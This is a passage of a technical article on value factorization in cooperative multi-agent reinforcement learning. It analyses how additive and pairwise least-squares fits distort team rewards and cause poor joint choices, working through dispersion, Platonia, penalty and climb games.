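A class of functions is linear if adding two members, or multiplying a member by any number, always gives another member. The value functions that a given set of factors can form by addition are a linear class that includes the constant functions. So the condition below applies to additive, pairwise and joint learners, but not in general to designs that combine their terms by more flexible rules.

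Write P(R) for the least-squares fit to a reward R under a given sampling distribution. It has two useful properties:

- The errors R − P(R) average zero and are uncorrelated with every function in the class. If some function were correlated with them, adding a little of it to the fit would lower the squared error, so the fit would not be the best one.
- The fit to a difference is the difference of the fits: P(R₁ − R₂) = P(R₁) − P(R₂).

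Now let D = R₁ − R₂ be the difference between two rewards. By the second property, their fits differ only by a constant exactly when P(D) is a constant. By the first, P(D) is a constant exactly when D is uncorrelated with every function in the class. This gives the condition:

*Two rewards have the same fit up to a constant exactly when their difference is uncorrelated, under the sampling distribution, with every function in the class.*

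A factored value function is a sum of terms that each depend on the joint choice of the agents in one factor, so we can check the condition one factor at a time. It holds exactly when, for every factor, the average of D is the same whatever that factor's agents choose.

In the six-agent dispersion games, the dense reward minus the sparse one is 2 for a 4–2 split, 1 for a 5–1 split and 0 otherwise. Its overall average is 1.125. The table shows its average when a group of agents makes a particular choice and the others choose at random (computed):

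| Size of group | How the group splits | Average of dense minus sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1–1 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2–0 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 3–0 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2–2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4–0 | 1.00 |

The condition holds for factors of up to three agents and fails for factors of four.

The same check works for the mixture of experts, where each term converges to the average reward for its own factor's choice. If the averages of D are all equal, every term shifts by the same constant, and so does the final estimate. The converse also holds, because the covariance of D with its own mixture estimate is the mean, over all factors, of the variance of these averages. If the estimate for D is constant, this covariance is zero, so every factor's averages must be equal.

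### How many rewards share an estimate?

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves a related result for agents that choose independently between two actions. Among functions built from terms that each involve at most k agents, only the best fit has the same average reward as the original and the same average difference for every group of up to k agents. For a single agent, the average difference is the average effect of switching its action. For a pair, it is how much switching one agent's action changes the effect of switching the other's, on average.

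For six agents and complete pairs, two reward functions therefore have the same fit up to a constant if they agree on 21 numbers, six for the single agents and fifteen for the pairs. That leaves 43 independent ways to change the 64 reward values without changing the fit, except by a constant.

Some of these changes affect which joint action is best. Suppose a team earned 6 for a 4–2 split and nothing for any other split. The pairwise fit to this reward is 3.375 − 0.375d², where d is again the number of agents who would have to switch to make the split even. This fit has the same shape as the fits for the two dispersion games and is highest for a 3–3 split, which would earn nothing.

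### Equality up to a positive factor

A team that picks the joint action with the highest estimate makes the same choice if we multiply all the estimates by a positive number or add a constant to them. Two fits therefore lead to the same choice if P(R₁) = λP(R₂) + constant for some λ > 0. This holds exactly when R₁ − λR₂ is uncorrelated with every function in the class.

The two pump contracts (6 for a running pump, or 1 for each repaired part) are an example. If the technicians flip coins, one technician's repair completes the pump only when the other five have also done their repairs, which happens once in 32 times. The repair therefore raises the average payment by 6/32 = 0.1875 under the first contract and by 1 under the second. These effects and the average payment are all that an additive learner can store. With k repaired parts, its estimates are

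All-or-nothing contract: Q = 0.1875k − 0.469

Per-part contract: Q = k

The estimate for the all-or-nothing contract is therefore the same, up to a constant, as the estimate for a contract that pays 0.1875 per part. For a running pump, the estimate is 0.66 instead of 6.

Pairwise fits that are equal up to a positive factor are even more common in the dispersion games. If a reward depends only on how evenly the team splits, its pairwise fit under uniform sampling is a constant plus a multiple of d². Two such rewards therefore have the same fit, up to a constant and a positive factor, if their coefficients on d² have the same sign.

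### Factors of four agents

With groups of four, the estimates for the sparse and dense dispersion games no longer match. The weight for a product of four agents is 0.1875 in the sparse game and 0.0625 in the dense one, and this difference changes the shape of the fits:

| Split | Sparse reward | Sparse fit | Dense reward | Dense fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 3 | 2.06 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 4–2 | 0 | 0.94 | 2 | 2.19 |
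| 5–1 | 0 | −0.94 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 6–0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.19 |

These fits were calculated rather than learned in training. Castellini and colleagues trained networks with groups of four and five agents, but only on two other games.

The dense estimate still falls with every step away from an even split, but the sparse estimate falls and then rises again, so a 6–0 split gets the same value as a 4–2 split. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive factor can't turn one column into the other, and the correlation between the two fits is 0.89, down from 1 for pairs.

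Both fits now lack only the product of all six agents, which is always +1 or −1. Each fit is therefore off by the same amount for every joint action, 0.94 in the sparse game and 0.19 in the dense one. Groups of five don't reduce this error, because products of five have zero weight in both games, so only the joint learner removes it.

Separating two rewards with complete groups of four takes 57 independent quantities, almost as many as the 64 joint actions. Adding a single group of four to the complete pairs would be enough to make the fits differ in shape, but only through that group's own term.

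### Different training data

The condition also depends on the sampling distribution. If three of the six agents each choose the first action in 90% of the examples and the other three each choose it in 10%, all independently, the data cluster around one perfect split.

According to the formula Wang and colleagues derived, an agent's two terms in an additive learner differ by as much as the average rewards for its two actions. Take an agent from the first group. If it makes its usual choice, the team splits evenly when exactly two of the other five agents also choose the first action, which has probability 0.6345. If it makes the other choice, an even split requires exactly three of them to choose the first action, which has probability 0.2017. In the sparse game, the gap is therefore 3 × (0.6345 − 0.2017) = 1.30.

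In the dense game, the usual choice earns 1 more than the alternative if at most two of the others choose the first action, and 1 less otherwise. These cases have probabilities 0.775 and 0.225, so the average gap is 0.55. Agents in the second group have the same gaps in favour of their own usual action. Under uniform sampling, both gaps are zero.

The additive estimates therefore rise by 1.30 in one game and 0.55 in the other for each agent that makes its usual choice, and they no longer differ by only a constant. But one estimate is still 2.36 times the other plus a constant, so an additive learner ranks the joint actions the same way in both games.

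Given the same data, a pairwise learner does learn estimates of different shapes for the two games. For two agents from the same group, the average second difference is +0.79 in the sparse game and −0.44 in the dense one. Because the signs differ, multiplying one estimate by a positive factor cannot produce the other. In the sparse game, one agent's unusual choice usually ruins the split, so a second one lowers the reward only a little further.

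Even an additive learner can tell two rewards apart when the data are uneven. Suppose five of the pump's technicians make their repairs in 90% of the examples and the sixth in only half. Under the all-or-nothing contract, a repair by the sixth technician raises the average payment by 3.54, and a repair by any of the others raises it by 1.97. Under the per-part contract, every repair still raises it by 1, so the two sets of numbers don't differ by a common factor.

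The data can also depend on the learner's own estimates. Castellini and colleagues tested this by drawing each joint action with probability proportional to e^Q(a), where Q is the current estimate. If learners in both games sampled this way, starting from the pairwise fits under uniform sampling, they would initially draw the same data, because their estimates differ only by a constant and adding a constant to Q doesn't change the probabilities. But refitting to those data gives estimates that fall by 0.97d² in the sparse game and 0.54d² in the dense one (computed). After one round, the two learners would sample differently, although they would still rank the joint actions in the same order.

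### Reward equivalence and identifiability

A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards lead to the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) and the same data, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why this happens for a softmax policy, which takes better actions more often but not always. The policy depends only on differences between the values of actions, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that changes to the reward for events that never occur also cannot be detected. Likewise, our learners cannot detect a change to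 the reward for a joint action that never appears in the training data.

In these cases, the method has no access to the reward. A pairwise learner does have access to it, but loses information when it compresses 64 numbers into 22. The closest parallel is in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), where the reward cannot be recovered exactly from a fixed pair of policies if a certain system of linear equations is not invertible. The step from a reward to its pairwise fit is also not invertible.

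*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework that covers both kinds of ambiguity. For any object that can be computed from a reward, such as a policy or a set of preferences, it groups together all rewards that produce the same object. An exact value function leaves very little ambiguity about the reward, and none in a one-shot game whose reward depends only on the joint action, because there the value function is the reward. The ambiguity in the dispersion games therefore comes from the restricted form of the value function.

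In this framework, ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, grouping rewards by their optimal policies is harmless when the goal is to find an optimal policy. Grouping them by their pairwise fits does not guarantee this, because it puts the reward for 4–2 splits in the same group as the sparse dispersion reward, ignoring constants.

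Measures of distance between rewards use a different criterion. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which is unaffected by positive scaling and by potential shaping, a class of bonuses that never change the best policy. In a one-shot game, these bonuses amount to a constant, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The sparse and dense dispersion rewards have a correlation of 0.80 under uniform sampling, so their distance is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (computed), while the distance between their pairwise fits is 0.

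The sparse and dense rewards rank policies differently. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem about when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In a one-shot game, this requires one reward to be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which is not true of the dispersion rewards. For example, suppose one team always splits 5–1, and another splits evenly a quarter of the time and otherwise all chooses the same option. The two rewards rank these teams in opposite orders, because the first team averages 1 in the dense game and 0 in the sparse one, while the second averages 0.75 in both.

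The measured distance between two rewards also depends on the data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC can be badly wrong when the sample covers only a few of the possible transitions (each a state, an action and the state that follows). The paper distinguishes this problem from sparse rewards and introduces a new distance to handle it. Better coverage would not separate the two dispersion games, because their pairwise fits match even when every joint action is equally common.

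### The error left after training

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous. So no further calculation on a pairwise estimate can recover information lost in the fit. Measuring the error avoids this limit because it compares the estimate with the observed rewards.

A practitioner can measure this error without knowing the reward function, by sampling new joint actions and comparing their rewards with the estimates. For complete pairs, the error is 1.41 in the sparse dispersion game and 0.09 in the dense one.

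The raw error depends on the units of the reward, so it is better to divide it by the variance of the rewards, which gives the share of the variance that the fit misses. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for the share that the fit captures. That share doesn't change if we multiply the reward by a positive number or add a constant. The fit misses 73% of the variance in the sparse dispersion game and 15% in the dense one. For the additive learner and the pump, it misses 90% under the all-or-nothing contract and none under the per-part contract.

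A large error can also mean that training is unfinished. To check, we can average the errors separately for each joint action of the agents in each factor. At the least-squares fit, these averages are all zero, apart from sampling noise. With six agents and a factor for every pair, there are 60 averages. If some are clearly not zero, more training would help. If the reward is random, part of the error is noise, which we can estimate by repeating the same joint actions.

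The test works only if the sample contains successes. When twelve technicians each flip a coin, there is only about a one-in-five chance that the pump runs in at least one of 1,000 attempts. If it never runs, every reward in the sample is zero, so the variance is also zero.

Even an accurate measurement of the error doesn't show whether the estimate is highest for the right joint action. Consider a reward of 2.25 for a 4–2 split, −3.75 for a 6–0 split and 0 for the others. It has the same pairwise fit as the sparse dispersion reward, including the constant. The error is also the same, 1.41, because each individual error has the same size and the opposite sign. But here the perfect split has the highest estimate and earns nothing. Playing a perfect split once is enough to tell the two rewards apart, because the estimate is 1.5 for both, but the sparse dispersion reward gives 3 and this one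 gives 0.

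## When does the distorted estimate make a team choose badly?

In the sparse dispersion game, complete pairs learn a distorted estimate under the factored rule. This doesn't make the team choose badly if it takes the top-rated joint action, because every perfect split still ranks first.

This assumes that someone picks a single joint action for the whole team. Garrido-Merchán points out that when several joint actions are optimal, agents who each pick one separately and play their part in it may together produce a worse joint action. The dispersion game has 20 perfect splits, and each agent chooses option 0 in ten of them. If every agent privately picked a perfect split at random and played its part, the team would do no better than if each agent flipped a coin.

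### Softmax choice in the dispersion games

Learners often don't take the top-rated joint action every time, because they need to keep trying others. Under a softmax rule, the probability of a joint action is proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much the choice varies. The gaps between the estimates now matter as well as their order. At temperature 1, a six-agent team would reach each split this often (computed):

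| Split | True sparse values | True dense values | Pairwise estimate, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 90% | 61% | 46% |
| 4–2 | 7% | 34% | 48% |
| 5–1 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 6–0 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last column covers both games because their pairwise estimates differ only by a constant, which does not affect a softmax choice. The team therefore behaves identically in both games, and only the reward differs. Compared with a team that uses the true values, it loses an average reward of 1.32 in the sparse game and 0.16 in the dense one. Castellini and colleagues report the same two losses for their trained networks. Most of the misses are 4–2 splits, which get a reward of 2 in the dense game and 0 in the sparse one.

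The mixture of experts does worse because its estimates are so flat. With complete pairs, a softmax team splits perfectly 32% of the time in the sparse game, barely more than the 31% it would get from coin flips.

Larger teams lose more from the distorted estimate. With twelve agents and complete pairs trained by the factored rule, the team would split perfectly 36% of the time in the sparse game, compared with 99% with the true values (computed).

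Lowering the temperature to about 0.14 would let the six-agent team with the pairwise estimate split perfectly 90% of the time, as it would with the true values at temperature 1. But to choose this temperature, a designer would have to know how much the estimate understates the gap. No temperature helps if the wrong joint action has the highest estimate.

### The Platonia dilemma

The distorted estimate makes a team choose badly in a game that Castellini and colleagues adapted from a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. In the puzzle, a trillionaire gathers 20 people and promises a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram by noon the next day, provided nobody else does. In the cooperative version, six agents each choose to send or stay idle, and the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends and nothing otherwise. Six of the 64 joint actions succeed.

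The least-squares fits under uniform sampling depend only on the number of senders (computed):

| Senders | Joint actions | Reward | Additive fit | Pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.81 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1.69 | 1.13 |

Both fits are highest when nobody sends, which earns nothing. The trained networks made the same choice. Castellini and colleagues report that the top-rated joint action loses the full 6 for every learner with factors of one, two or three agents, under both training rules. Only the joint learner chose correctly. The additive learner's error was 2.22, against a computed 2.21, and the error for complete pairs matched the computed 1.69.

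This is hard to see from the usual measures of quality. Complete pairs capture 45% of the variance of this reward, but only 27% in the sparse dispersion game, where they lead the team to choose correctly. They also rank 62 of the 64 joint actions correctly, but their one serious mistake is at the top of the ranking, so the team loses the whole reward.

A softmax team would do better than one that always takes the top-rated joint action. At temperature 1, the softmax team succeeds, meaning exactly one agent sends, 28% of the time with the additive estimate and 25% with the pairwise one (computed). Even coin flips succeed 9% of the time. The pairwise estimate has the smaller error but gives the worse result because it rates "nobody sends" further above the other joint actions.

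### Why the estimates favour silence

Suppose five of the six agents choose at random. If the remaining agent sends, the team succeeds only when the other five are all idle, which has probability 1/32. If it stays idle, the team succeeds when exactly one of the others sends, which has probability 5/32. The average reward is therefore 0.9375 for staying idle and 0.1875 for sending. An additive learner stores this difference of 0.75 for every agent, so its estimate is the same, up to a constant, as the estimate for a dense reward that gives 0.75 for each idle agent. That dense reward is highest when every agent stays idle.

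When an all-or-nothing reward is the same for every success, the additive learner under uniform sampling picks for each agent the action that agent takes in most of the successful joint actions. The pump has only one successful joint action, in which every technician makes a repair, so the learner picks all the repairs and the pump runs. In the Platonia dilemma, each agent is idle in five of the six successes, so the learner picks idling for all six agents and the team fails.

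Pairs have the same problem. With the other four agents choosing at random, a pair earns 1.5 on average if both agents stay idle, 0.375 if one sends, and 0 if both send. Every pair therefore does best by staying idle, and all fifteen pairs can do so at once. Under the mixture of experts, where each term learns these averages directly, the estimate is 1.5 for no senders and 1.125 for one sender.

Under the factored rule, the pairwise fit with s senders is 0.375(s − 4)² − 0.375, which curves upwards and so cannot peak at one sender. The upward curve comes mostly from cases where exactly one of the other four agents is sending. In those cases, one extra sender makes the team fail, and a second changes nothing. They are four times as common as cases where the other four are all idle, in which one sender makes the team succeed and a second makes it fail.

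Complete triples give exactly the same fit as complete pairs, and Castellini and colleagues report an error of 1.69 for both. In this game, the fits match only because the team has six agents. The weight for a product of three agents is proportional to 6 − n, where n is the number of agents in the team, so it is zero only when n is six. But the additive learner makes the wrong choice in every team of three or more, and the pairwise learner does so in every team of four or more (computed).

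The dispersion game avoids this because its two options are interchangeable. If all agents switch, the reward stays the same, so the pairwise fit must have its highest or lowest point at an even split. The fit bends downwards, so this point is a peak, and the game also rewards an even split. Symmetry alone does not guarantee this match. The reward paid only for 4–2 splits is just as symmetric, but its fit also peaks at 3–3, which earns nothing. In the Platonia dilemma, sending and staying idle are not interchangeable, so the fit need not peak at the rewarded outcome.

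### Is imbalance the cause?

Castellini and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the failure probably happens because, from one agent's point of view, the high reward follows one action more often than the other. They still presented this as a hypothesis in 2021. The calculation supports it for this game, since the reward follows idling five times as often as sending.

We can test the idea by changing the training data so that the imbalance disappears. If every agent independently sends with probability 1/6, sending and staying idle earn the same on average. (Castellini and colleagues note that this is also the game's only symmetric equilibrium: if all agents follow the same random rule, none of them can gain by changing its own.) The computed fits are then:

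- The additive estimate is 2.41 for every joint action, so the learner has no basis for choosing.
- The pairwise estimate is 0.96 for no senders, 3.86 for one and 3.28 for two, and it is lower for larger numbers. Exactly one sender now has the highest estimate.

Removing the imbalance therefore corrects the pairwise learner's choice, but it only takes the additive learner from a wrong preference to no preference.

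But imbalance does not fully explain bad choices. The pump has an even stronger imbalance, because a failure to repair is never rewarded, yet the additive learner chooses correctly. The reward for 4–2 splits has no imbalance, and the pairwise learner still chooses wrongly. An imbalance is harmful when the actions it favours do not succeed together.

It also matters whether an agent's better action stays the same whatever the others do. It does in the pump, where a repair never lowers the reward, but not in the Platonia dilemma, where sending is right if nobody else sends and wrong if exactly one other agent does. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts payoff tables by how consistently their rows and columns can be ordered. It considers monotonic designs, such as the additive learner, the simplest of them, in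 which raising one agent's term never lowers the team's estimate. These designs easily find the best joint action when the order is consistent, sometimes find it when the order is partly consistent, and struggle when there is hardly any consistent order.

### When one repair is enough

The same difficulty can make agents do too much instead of too little. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a system with two failed parts, each with its own agent. Repairs cost c₁ and c₂, and a failure of the system costs c_f, which is much larger. In a series system both parts must work, and in a parallel system one is enough:

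| Agents' choices | Series system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −c_f | −c_f |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −(c_f + c₁) | −c₁ |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −(c_f + c₂) | −c₂ |
| Both repair | −(c₁ + c₂) | −(c₁ + c₂) |

Bhustali and colleagues prove that, in both systems, the additive fit favours repair by c_f/2 − c₁ for the first agent and c_f/2 − c₂ for the second, so both agents repair. This is right in the series system, but in the parallel system the team pays for one repair it doesn't need.

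The parallel reward exceeds the series reward by c_f when exactly one agent repairs and equals it otherwise. The average difference is therefore c_f/2 whichever action an agent takes, so the two rewards have the same fit up to a constant. An additive learner can't represent the rule that one agent should repair only if the other does not. The mistake does much less harm here than in the Platonia dilemma, since the system still works.

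Bhustali and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer simulated maintenance tasks with four parts. When all four parts had to work, VDN's best run cost 746.64, about the same as the near-optimal 747.54. When one working part was enough, it cost 58.18, 15% more than the near-optimal 50.41. VDN's additive form probably explains only part of this gap. The tasks also have many steps, and the agents are uncertain about the state of their parts. Even the best decentralized method, which isn't additive, cost 6.3% more than the near-optimal solution.

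### The penalty game

In the penalty game, the team can also lose reward when its agents fail to coordinate. Six agents each choose between two risky actions, A and B, and a cautious action, C. The team earns 6 if all choose A or all choose B, and 3 if all choose C. It earns 0 if some but not all choose C, and −6 if nobody chooses C but the agents split between A and B. Of the 729 joint actions, two are optimal and 62 carry the penalty. The reward is not strictly sparse, because the team also earns a positive reward when all choose C, and failures can earn either 0 or −6.

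Castellini and colleagues report these results:

| Learner | Error | Error on the two optima | Optima found | Reward lost by top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.60 | 18.21 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Additive | 2.18 | 63.71 | 0 | 3 |
| Complete pairs | 1.29 | 79.66 | 0 | 6 |
| Complete triples | 0.54 | 82.77 | 0 | 3 |

None of the learners built from small factors found either optimum. Complete triples had the lowest error overall but the highest error on the two optimal joint actions.

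Castellini and colleagues attribute the failure to the large gap between the rewards. The agents can earn a lot by coordinating perfectly, but they usually miscoordinate and are often penalized. The averages support this explanation, since with random partners A and B each earn −0.74 and C earns 0.01. Relative overgeneralization means rating an action low because it usually fails with random partners, even though it is best with the right ones. Garrido-Merchán describes the same problem in a two-agent penalty game. The best outcome there has a reward of 10, but the rewards for the action that leads to it span 30 units, compared with 4 for the cautious action, so averaging over the partner's choices makes that action look much worse.

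The least-squares fits show why adding pairs makes the team's choice worse (computed):

| Joint action | Reward | Additive | Complete pairs | Complete triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A, or all B | 6 | −2.00 | −2.67 | −1.77 |
| All C | 3 | 2.52 | −4.64 | 5.90 |
| Three C and three A | 0 | 0.26 | 0.84 | −0.44 |

The additive learner picks C for everyone and earns 3. One cautious agent is enough to prevent the penalty, and a second adds little. A learner that also models pairs of agents can represent this diminishing benefit, but it extends the pattern so far that it gives six cautious agents a very low estimate. It gives its highest estimate to a half-cautious team, which earns nothing. Adding triples corrects this, and the learner picks C for everyone again.

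For pairs and triples, the trained networks' estimates for the optima were even lower than those of these fits. With complete triples, the published error corresponds to an estimate of about −3.1, compared with −1.8 in the exact fit. The training method may be partly responsible. RMSprop divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, including the current one, which reduces the influence of rare, large errors. But the training method doesn't explain the wrong choice, because the exact fits also put both optima below zero.

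The joint learner can represent the reward exactly, but each of its 729 outputs got only about 137 examples, and its training was unfinished. Its error is three times that of complete triples, but only about 3% of that error comes from the two optima, compared with about 42% for the triples. The average loss of 0.90 and its spread across the 10 runs are consistent with the learner choosing an optimum in seven runs and all C in three.

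Agents who choose separately could still choose badly even if their value estimates were exact. If each agent independently picked one of the two optima at random and played its part, the team would almost always mix A and B, and its average reward would be −5.6 (computed).

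## Does the size of the reward matter?

In the penalty game, a team receives a reward of 6 for perfect coordination, yet every learner built from small factors estimates that outcome's value as negative. A designer could try to correct this by increasing the reward for success, either by multiplying every reward by the same number or by raising only that one. These changes have different effects, and many training programs automatically rescale rewards, which can cancel either change.

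### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the least-squares fit by 10. The ranking of the joint actions and the share of the variance that the fit misses stay the same.

What does change is the behaviour of a softmax team, because it responds to the gaps between estimates. At temperature 1, a six-agent team would split perfectly this often (computed):

| Reward for a perfect split | Pairwise estimate, 3–3 split | Pairwise estimate, 4–2 split | Perfect splits, pairwise estimate | Perfect splits, true values |
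|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 37% | 55% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.125 | 46% | 90% |
| 30 | 15.0 | 11.25 | 97% | almost 100% |

For a softmax team, multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. The team does better because it varies its choices less, but its estimates are no more accurate.

In the Platonia dilemma, "nobody sends" has the highest estimate. No multiplier on the reward can correct this ranking, and a large one makes the team less likely to succeed. With complete pairs at temperature 1, the team's computed chance of success peaks at about 29% when the reward is around 4.5, then falls to 3% at a reward of 12 and to almost zero at 60.

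These figures assume that training reaches the exact fit. Castellini and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which takes steps whose size hardly depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is ten times as large, the outputs have to move ten times as far in steps of about the same size, so the same 100,000 examples might not be enough.

Larger rewards can also disrupt cooperation that agents have already learned. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) took cooperative agents, multiplied all their rewards and continued training them. They prove that multiplying the rewards does not change any preference or equilibrium of the game. But many agents use the same network to choose actions and estimate values. Larger rewards produce larger value targets, and the resulting updates also change the parts of the network that choose actions.

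To isolate this effect, Hao and colleagues compared three versions of the same agents. In the first, errors in the value estimate could change the shared part of the network. The second kept the value estimate but blocked those changes, and the third had no learned value estimate. They counted cooperation as lost after five failed evaluations in a row. In their main experiments, larger rewards made the first version lose cooperation more often, while the second was much more robust and the third never lost it. This result depended on the optimizer settings. With others, either all three versions kept cooperating or even the third lost cooperation. The experiments used two-agent social dilemmas, in which each agent has its own reward rather than a shared team reward.

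Increasing the rewards also causes problems when another value in the system stays fixed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) discusses schemes in which agents reward one another for cooperating. One scheme uses tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma example, a token must be worth at least 1. By its formula, that minimum would rise to 10 if all payoffs were ten times as large. Another scheme, which learns how much reward to give, achieved high cooperation with the original payoffs but did worse after a simple rescaling, although the dilemma was the same.

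### Raising only the reward for success

In the sparse dispersion game and the Platonia dilemma, every failure earns zero, so raising the reward for success is the same as multiplying every reward by a constant. The two would differ only if a safer outcome also earned a reward.

The climb game has such an outcome. In the version Castellini and colleagues use, six agents each choose one of three actions. The team earns 6 if all six choose the first action, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise. Of the 729 joint actions, one earns 6 and 64 earn 3.

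Suppose five of the agents choose at random. If the sixth takes the first action, the team succeeds only when all five others take it too, which has probability 1/243. If it takes either of the other actions, the team earns 3 whenever none of the five chooses the first, which has probability 32/243. For a success reward S, the averages are:

First action: S/243

Either other action: 3 × 32/243 = 96/243

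With S = 6, the first action earns 0.02 on average and the others earn 0.40. This is relative overgeneralization, as in the penalty game.

An additive learner stores only these averages, so it picks the first action only if S is above 96, or 32 times the safe reward. With n agents the threshold is 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which doubles with each additional agent. A team of twelve would need S above 6,144. More actions also raise the threshold. With four actions each, six agents would need S above 729.

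Crossing the threshold also leaves the learner with hardly any preference between the success and the safe outcome. At S = 97, their actual rewards are 97 and 3, but the additive fit gives them 0.41 and 0.39, so a softmax team would hardly distinguish them.

The same calculation for larger factors, trained by the factored rule, gives these results (computed):

| Value function | Estimate, all choose the first action (reward 6) | Estimate, nobody does (reward 3) | Success reward needed |
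|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −1.21 | 1.01 | above 96 |
| Complete pairs | 3.23 | 2.12 | above −6.9 |
| Complete triples | −0.72 | 2.62 | above 16 |
| Complete groups of four | 5.21 | 2.99 | above 2.5 |
| Complete groups of five | 5.21 | 2.99 | above 3.6 |
| Joint | 6 | 3 | above 3 |

The thresholds do not approach the true value of 3 steadily, and the threshold for pairs is absurd. A pairwise learner picks the first action for everyone even when that outcome earns nothing (S = 0), because it estimates 2.63 for all six choosing the first action and 2.04 for nobody choosing it. It would make the same choice if that outcome earned −6.

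This happens because the pairwise fit depends only on how many agents choose the first action, and it must be a parabola in that number. The reward falls from 3 to 0 as soon as one agent chooses the first action, and it stays at 0 until all six do. A parabola that falls steeply enough at the start must rise again later. The estimates for zero to six agents are 2.12, 0.64, −0.17, −0.32, 0.20, 1.38 and 3.23. All six agents choose the first action in only one of the 729 joint actions, so even a large error there adds little to the average error.

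Castellini and colleagues found that complete pairs were the only learner to identify the best joint action reliably. This success is an artefact of the fit, because the pairs would have picked the same joint action whether or not it was the best one. The result is therefore not a sign, as they took it to be, that small factors can give a good representation that is also easier to learn.

Complete triples failed, although they had a lower overall error than pairs (0.17 against 0.25). Castellini and colleagues suggest that larger factors improve the estimates for other joint actions at the expense of the best one. The exact fit is consistent with this, since it also puts the success below the safe outcome. The networks did even worse. Their squared error on the best joint action was 70.77, which implies an estimate of about −2.4, compared with −0.72 for the exact fit. Training had not converged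 to the exact fit, so a network trained this way would probably need a success reward well above 16.

As in the penalty game, the joint learner had not finished training. Its average loss of 2.70 is what we would expect if it picked the success in one run out of ten and the safe outcome in the other nine.

Under the mixture of experts, the computed thresholds are more regular, halving from 96 for single agents to 48 for complete pairs and 24 for complete triples. A success reward of 6 is below all three, so all of these learners should fail, and in the experiments they all did.

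### Where the problem was first noticed

The climb and penalty games go back to Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Their climbing game has two agents with three actions each. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, still used it as a test more than twenty years later. Its rewards are:

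| | Other agent: first | Other agent: second | Other agent: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| One agent: second | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| One agent: third | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With a random partner, the third action has the best average reward for both agents. Claus and Boutilier observed that the agents started there, earning 5. One agent then found that switching to its second action raised the reward to 6. The other followed, which raised it to 7, and they stayed there. To earn 11, both would have had to switch to their first action at once. If only one had switched, the reward would have been −30. For the first action to have the best average for both agents from the start, its reward would have to be more than 41 instead of 11 (computed).

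In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents earn 10 if they choose the same one of two risky actions, 2 if both choose the cautious action, and a penalty if they choose different risky actions. Claus and Boutilier found that the larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the best outcomes. If the partner acts at random, a risky action has a lower average reward than the cautious one once the penalty exceeds 8 (our calculation).

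This result comes from agents that learned a separate value for every joint action. Such an agent learns a value of 10 for matching on a risky action. But it chooses its own action by averaging the learned values over its estimate of what its partner will do, and early in training the partner acts almost at random. So agents that choose separately can still show relative overgeneralization, even when their value function can represent the reward.

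Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the name to Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative coevolution, where separate populations each evolve one part of a solution. A part's score depends on how well it does when combined with parts from the other populations, so a part that does fairly well in any combination can displace one that is excellent in the right combination. Panait and colleagues studied the effect in the same setting. Wei and Luke suggest that reinforcement learning researchers were slow to study it because their usual test games had so few actions.

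In one example, two agents earn 10 if both choose action a, but nothing if only one does. They earn 5 if both choose b, 7 if both choose c, and 6 if one chooses b and the other c. Across the other agent's three possible actions, the average reward is 3.33 for a, 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, so agents who go by averages end up choosing c and earning 7. If they judged each action by the best reward it had produced, they would choose a.

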